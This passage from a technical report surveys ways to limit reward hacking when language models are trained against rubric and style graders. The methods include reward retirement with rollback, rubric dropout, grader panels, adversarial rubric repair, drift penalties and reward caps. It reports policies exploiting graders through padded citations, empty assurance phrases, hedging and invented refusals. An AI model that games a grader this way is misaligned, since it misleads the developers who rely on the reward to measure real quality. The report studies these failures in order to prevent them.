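| 1,400 | 0.7723 | 0.7723 | 0.0011 | Keep |
| 1,500 | 0.7715 | 0.7723 | 0.0011 | Keep |
| 1,600 | 0.7719 | 0.7723 | 0.0002 | Drop |

The program returns to step 1,400 and repeats the last 200 steps with the next reward. In the worst case, the run would waste 400 steps on each of the six rewards, adding 2,400 steps (80%) to the planned 3,000. It would also need up to 55 evaluations on the development set.

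Hu and colleagues compared several versions of the method on the Chinese legal benchmark:

| Reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| All auxiliary rewards kept on | 0.7671 |
| Retirement without rollback | 0.7718 |
| Retirement and rollback | 0.7786 |

Rollback added 0.0068, hardly more than the difference of up to 0.0064 made by reordering the rewards. The full method beat the primary rewards alone by 0.0102, which is more convincing. Some of that lead may come from returning to good checkpoints, which developers can do with any reward.

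Results with the citation reward are more direct evidence that retirement limits exploitation. When the reward stayed on, the policy averaged 12.46 citations per answer. Under retirement and rollback it averaged 4.27, and it scored slightly higher on applying statutes (0.681 against 0.669).

No such evidence exists for style. Hu and colleagues didn't test the method with only the style reward removed, and their plot of the training run shows only the last two auxiliary rewards, so it is unclear how long the style reward stayed on. In the ordering experiment, the two runs with style fourth scored highest and the run with style first scored lowest. This may well be chance, because there were only five runs and the other rewards changed places too.

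The retirement rule also works poorly for style, because the development score measures legal performance. Suppose the style reward makes the prose more neutral but has no effect on the verdicts. The checkpoint with the best development score may then be from before training on that reward, and rolling back to it would erase what the policy had learned about style. The rule may also keep a reward that teaches hedging, because the development score doesn't measure hedging.

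A reward can also be kept by chance. A rise of 0.0005 in the development score is enough to keep it, and if that score only fluctuates at random, at least one of four new scores will beat the starting score 80% of the time. The probability is lower for the style reward, because its starting score is already the best from an earlier turn. A team that wants better style for its own sake should also track style scores from a reference grader and return to a checkpoint where neither measure has dropped.

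### Hiding part of the criteria

Dropping a reward stops the policy from exploiting it further, but also from learning anything more from it. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward but calculates it from a different random selection of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same selection so that GRPO can compare them fairly. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing in the steps where that criterion is left out.

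The study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference grader on separate test questions. The table shows the scores it gave, in percent, where "late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Task and model size | All criteria: peak | All criteria: late | Half hidden: peak | Half hidden: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
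| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the 8B model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Stopping training at the peak would have helped far more, since the run without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the dropout run's late average. But finding the peak requires a reference grader or another stopping signal, which dropout doesn't need.

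The smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4B model on medicine with half the criteria hidden. The second run averaged 23.1 in the late period, no better than the 23.2 without dropout.

In the 8B medical runs, hiding between 20% and 50% of the criteria helped at least slightly. Hiding 60% did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

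Yang, Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical intuition for why dropout might work, though they don't consider it proven. If *f* is the probability of hiding a criterion, an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has this mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Here *wₖ* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *δₖ* is how far the answer scores above the group's average on it. On average, dropout shrinks every lead by the same factor, which makes no difference under GRPO. It also adds noise, mostly to answers whose lead comes from one criterion. With half the criteria hidden, the noise in such a lead is as large as the lead's average. If the same lead is spread evenly over five criteria, the noise is 45% as large. The trained model should therefore be slower to learn tricks that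 satisfy a single criterion than to learn broad improvements.

Dropout can't work on a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Steps where the program hides the score have no style reward, and the advantages in the other steps are unchanged, so the policy would learn the same bad habits more slowly. Separate scores for formality, neutral wording and balance would not be enough either, because Yang, Guo and colleagues always keep at least three criteria, which would leave none to drop. Their medical training prompts had between 8 and 67 criteria each.

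A style score could be split into nine yes-or-no criteria:

- **Formality:** no slang or contractions, no conversational phrases, no unclear references
- **Neutral wording:** no loaded words, no emotional asides, no disputed claims stated as fact
- **Balance:** the tenant's main argument, the landlord's main argument, reasons for the conclusion

Some of these criteria overlap, since a slang expression is often also conversational. If the program hides each of the two criteria in half of the steps, independently of the other, both are hidden in only a quarter. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tested hiding similar criteria together, which improved the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 comes from the setting with two runs of each kind, where comparing the earlier runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

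Dropout may help less with style than with content. In the 8B medical run with half the criteria hidden, the share of communication criteria that the reference grader accepted at step 600 rose only from 35.4% to 35.9%, while the share for awareness of context rose from 31.3% to 44.0%. Dropout also can't correct a bias that affects every criterion. If a declaration of impartiality raises the grader's verdict on all nine criteria, it earns a reward whichever are hidden.

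The method needs no extra calls when one call grades all the criteria. If each criterion has its own call, the program can skip the calls for hidden criteria and do about half as much grading.

### Stronger graders and panels

A stronger grader makes fewer errors that can be exploited, but it is expensive. At the prices that Yang, Guo and colleagues list, GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million input tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs $3. Reading 512 answers of 4,800 tokens at each step would cost about $0.37 with GPT-4o-mini and $7.37 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over 1,000 steps, that is about $370 or $7,400, excluding the prompts and explanations.

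A grader's size is a poor guide to whether it is strong enough. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority verdict of their reference panel on medical answers. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of verdicts, nearly as often as the six times larger GPT-OSS-120B (92.1%). Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, because it wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B therefore looks like a good choice for its size, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy against it, and differences between graders can grow during training.

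Letting the grader reason before it scores also takes more compute. In the experiments of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the reasoning graders used 32 GPUs, as many as the policy's training. More reasoning led to better policies, as judged by the reference grader, but only when the training grader had learned from the reference grader's reasoning. That makes the two graders less independent, which may partly explain why both gave high scores to the policy's invented refusals.

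Hu and colleagues already used a strong grader, Gemini 3 Pro, which was also one of the three models on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel. They would probably gain more from better criteria than from a stronger grader, which wouldn't help with faults that the criteria leave out.

Another option is a panel of graders from different model families, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested this on school mathematics. The policy, a 4B Qwen model, received a reward based on the probability that each of four models assigned to "Yes" in response to the question "Is the answer correct?" One of the four was the policy itself, and the others came from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

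The panel's reward was smoother than a single grader's, but with either one, accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to use empty phrases that most of the panel accepted, such as assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion. The reward averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities, which penalizes a single low score more than a plain average does, so the panel was not especially lenient. If three models put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 0.29, whereas a plain average would be 0.68. All four models were small, so a panel of frontier models may take longer to exploit.

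Requiring a unanimous vote makes a panel stricter still. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of training agents to use graphical interfaces, describes a system that grades each attempt several times and accepts it only if all the verdicts agree. According to the survey, this drastically reduces false passes.

For a style reward, however, false deductions may do more harm than false passes. Suppose each of three graders wrongly lowers the score of 7.5% of good answers, and their errors are independent. About 21% of good answers will lose marks if the reward is the lowest of the three scores, but only 1.6% will if it is the median. The median is therefore the better choice when most answers are already good, though it does not protect against a phrase that two of the graders overrate. Both methods require three times as many gradings as using one grader.

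Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the grader the correct answers to some of the training questions. With answers to 1% of the questions, accuracy declined only slightly instead of collapsing, and with 10% it stayed stable. Style has no correct answer, but for balance, a list of the material facts and arguments in a case would be close to one. Lawyers could write such lists for 1% of the training cases, and the grader could check balance against them. With 32 questions per step, that would be about one question every three steps. Nobody has tested whether so few would be enough for balance.

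### Repairing the criteria before training

Developers can also look for gaps in the criteria before the policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, published in October, automate the search with a system called RubricArmor. It works in rounds:

1. An attacker, which is a prompted language model, writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task. It also names the fault.
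2. A grader checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge that can't see the criteria checks that the fault is present and serious.
4. A repair model revises the criteria.
5. The grader confirms that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria have survived.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

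The slanted extract about the withheld rent shows how this could work for style. It gets a 1 under the legal descriptions, and a quality judge with the case file can confirm that it leaves out the tenant's two reports. A criterion that requires each side's main argument would fix this. A second attack might hedge every finding, which could prompt a criterion that requires definite findings wherever the evidence supports them.

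Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the criteria by using them to choose the better of two answers. RubricArmor's criteria picked the right one in 77.09% of cases, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for criteria written in one attempt. Accuracy was only 71.69% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing real answers, and on one set of chat questions the revised criteria then did worse than the originals. The researchers suspect that repairs for unconfirmed faults penalise valid answers.

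Policies trained on RubricArmor's criteria had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small Qwen models, although some of the leads were narrow. They also led on all the measures that adjust for length or formatting. This is only indirect evidence of less exploitation, because the researchers didn't track how far the training reward drifted from a reference grader's scores.

Running the attacks is expensive when every question has its own criteria, but developers could run them once for a shared set of style criteria. They could then afford a strong model in each role and a lawyer to check each revision. They should also grade a fixed set of good answers after each repair, in case a new criterion penalises legitimate findings, such as a finding of cruelty.

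### Penalising drift from the starting model

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves away from the model it started as. The usual way is to subtract a penalty from the reward. For each token, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives it approximately as

$$\text{penalty} \approx \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)$$

where *π* is the probability that the policy gives to the token *yₜ*, *π_ref* is the probability that the starting model gave it, and *β* sets the strength. The idea is that the grader's scores are most reliable for text like the starting model's.

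The KL penalty is a weak defence against stock phrases. Suppose training makes "having regard to" 100 times as likely at some point in an answer, and nearly all of the change is in the first word. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with *β* at 0.001 the penalty for the phrase is about 0.0046. If the phrase raises the style score by half a point, the gain is more than 100 times the penalty. With *β* at 0.1 the penalty would be about 0.46 and would almost cancel the gain, but it would penalise real improvements more, because rewriting a slanted paragraph changes far more words than adding a phrase.

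In Liu, Yu and colleagues' tests, drift penalties with strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 did not prevent exploitation. Among developers of large models, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while the team behind Kimi K2 kept it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

That paper's own method, gradient regularization, favours solutions where small changes to the model don't change the reward sharply. It did better than training with or without a drift penalty, both in mathematics and in training on human preferences. Periodically replacing the reference copy with the current policy also improved on ordinary GRPO, but using a smaller penalty from the start did not have the same effect. None of these experiments involved a style grader. A drift penalty may still be worth using to keep training stable,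 but developers shouldn't count on it to stop the policy from exploiting the grader.

### Capping the reward

A legal answer needs to be formal and neutral enough for its purpose, but making it more formal than that adds little value. Developers can therefore cap the reward at a level they consider good enough.

On the three-level scale, the only useful cap is 0.5. Answers scoring 0.5 and 1 would then get the same reward, and only answers scoring 0 would get less. If 3% of answers score 0 and the scores are independent, 78% of groups of eight would give no style signal, compared with 23% without the cap. Training would push the policy much less towards exploiting the grader, but it would also not push it to remove isolated emotional asides.

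With nine yes-or-no criteria, developers can set a better cap by giving full reward for meeting any eight. If the grader mistakenly marked down a plainly stated finding for loaded words, the answer would still get full reward if it met the other eight criteria. The policy would then have less reason to hedge. But an answer with a real fault on one criterion would also get full reward, so developers should still require essential criteria, such as stating each side's main argument.

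*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested caps on rewards that steer a model while it writes, without training it. Caps reduced exploitation, but they gave excellent answers the same reward as acceptable ones, and the results were sometimes worse than with no cap. That lost distinction matters less for style, because developers often need only acceptable writing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use a softer version. They normalise each reward separately within the group, then multiply it by a weight that shrinks as its average score *s* approaches the maximum:

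$$\tilde{w} = w\,(1-s)^{\gamma}$$

With *w* and *γ* set to 1, a style score that averages 0.90 gets a weight of 0.10, and one that averages 0.98 gets only 0.02. A task score that averages 0.77 gets 0.23. The weighted rewards are added and then normalised over the whole batch of questions, not within each group, so the weights don't cancel out when all the answers in a group have the same task score. At a weight of 0.02, a single slip with a style advantage of −2.65 contributes only −0.05 to the sum, even in such a group.

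In mathematics, where the easier rewards were for length and format, models trained with this method solved more problems than models trained with separate normalisation and fixed weights in 12 of 15 comparisons. Each result came from a single training run.

A style reward's weight would shrink as exploitation pushed the average score towards 1, but by then the policy would already have learned the habit, and reducing the weight wouldn't undo it. The method also depends on the grader's severity. If a harsh grader's average never rises above 0.6, the style weight never falls below 0.4, however good the writing is. Developers could avoid this by setting the weight from a reference grader's average, measured every 100 steps or so.

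### Teaching style without a reward

Developers may not need a style reward, because a model can also learn style from examples. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 2.73 million Chinese legal examples before reinforcement learning. This raised its average legal score from 0.6406 to 0.7667, and reinforcement learning added only 0.0119. With reinforcement learning alone, the score reached 0.6735.

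These scores measure legal performance, but the model probably learned style from the examples as well, since their answers came from judicial documents. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned model already wrote formally and neutrally. If it nearly always did, the style reward could have improved its style only slightly.

Models also learn bad habits from examples. The reasoning traces in Hu and colleagues' data came from DeepSeek-R1, so their model may have picked up phrases that DeepSeek-R1 uses often. Developers can check for this before training by counting phrases in the examples and having lawyers read a sample. They can also use a grader to remove badly written examples. The grader's biases would still affect which examples remain, but the policy would not be producing new text at every step to raise its score.

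Describing the style briefly in the prompt for every answer takes even less work, and developers can change the description in minutes if it causes too much hedging. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, putting the criteria in the instructions worked better than training on them. If the instructions work but developers don't want to include them every time, they can collect good answers written with the instructions and fine-tune the model on those answers, with the instructions removed from the prompts.

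The grader is then needed only for evaluation, where its mistakes do less harm because no policy is trained on its scores. They can still mislead a team that tries 20 versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, since that version may just suit the grader's biases. Lawyers should compare its output on new cases with output from the original instructions, without knowing which is which.
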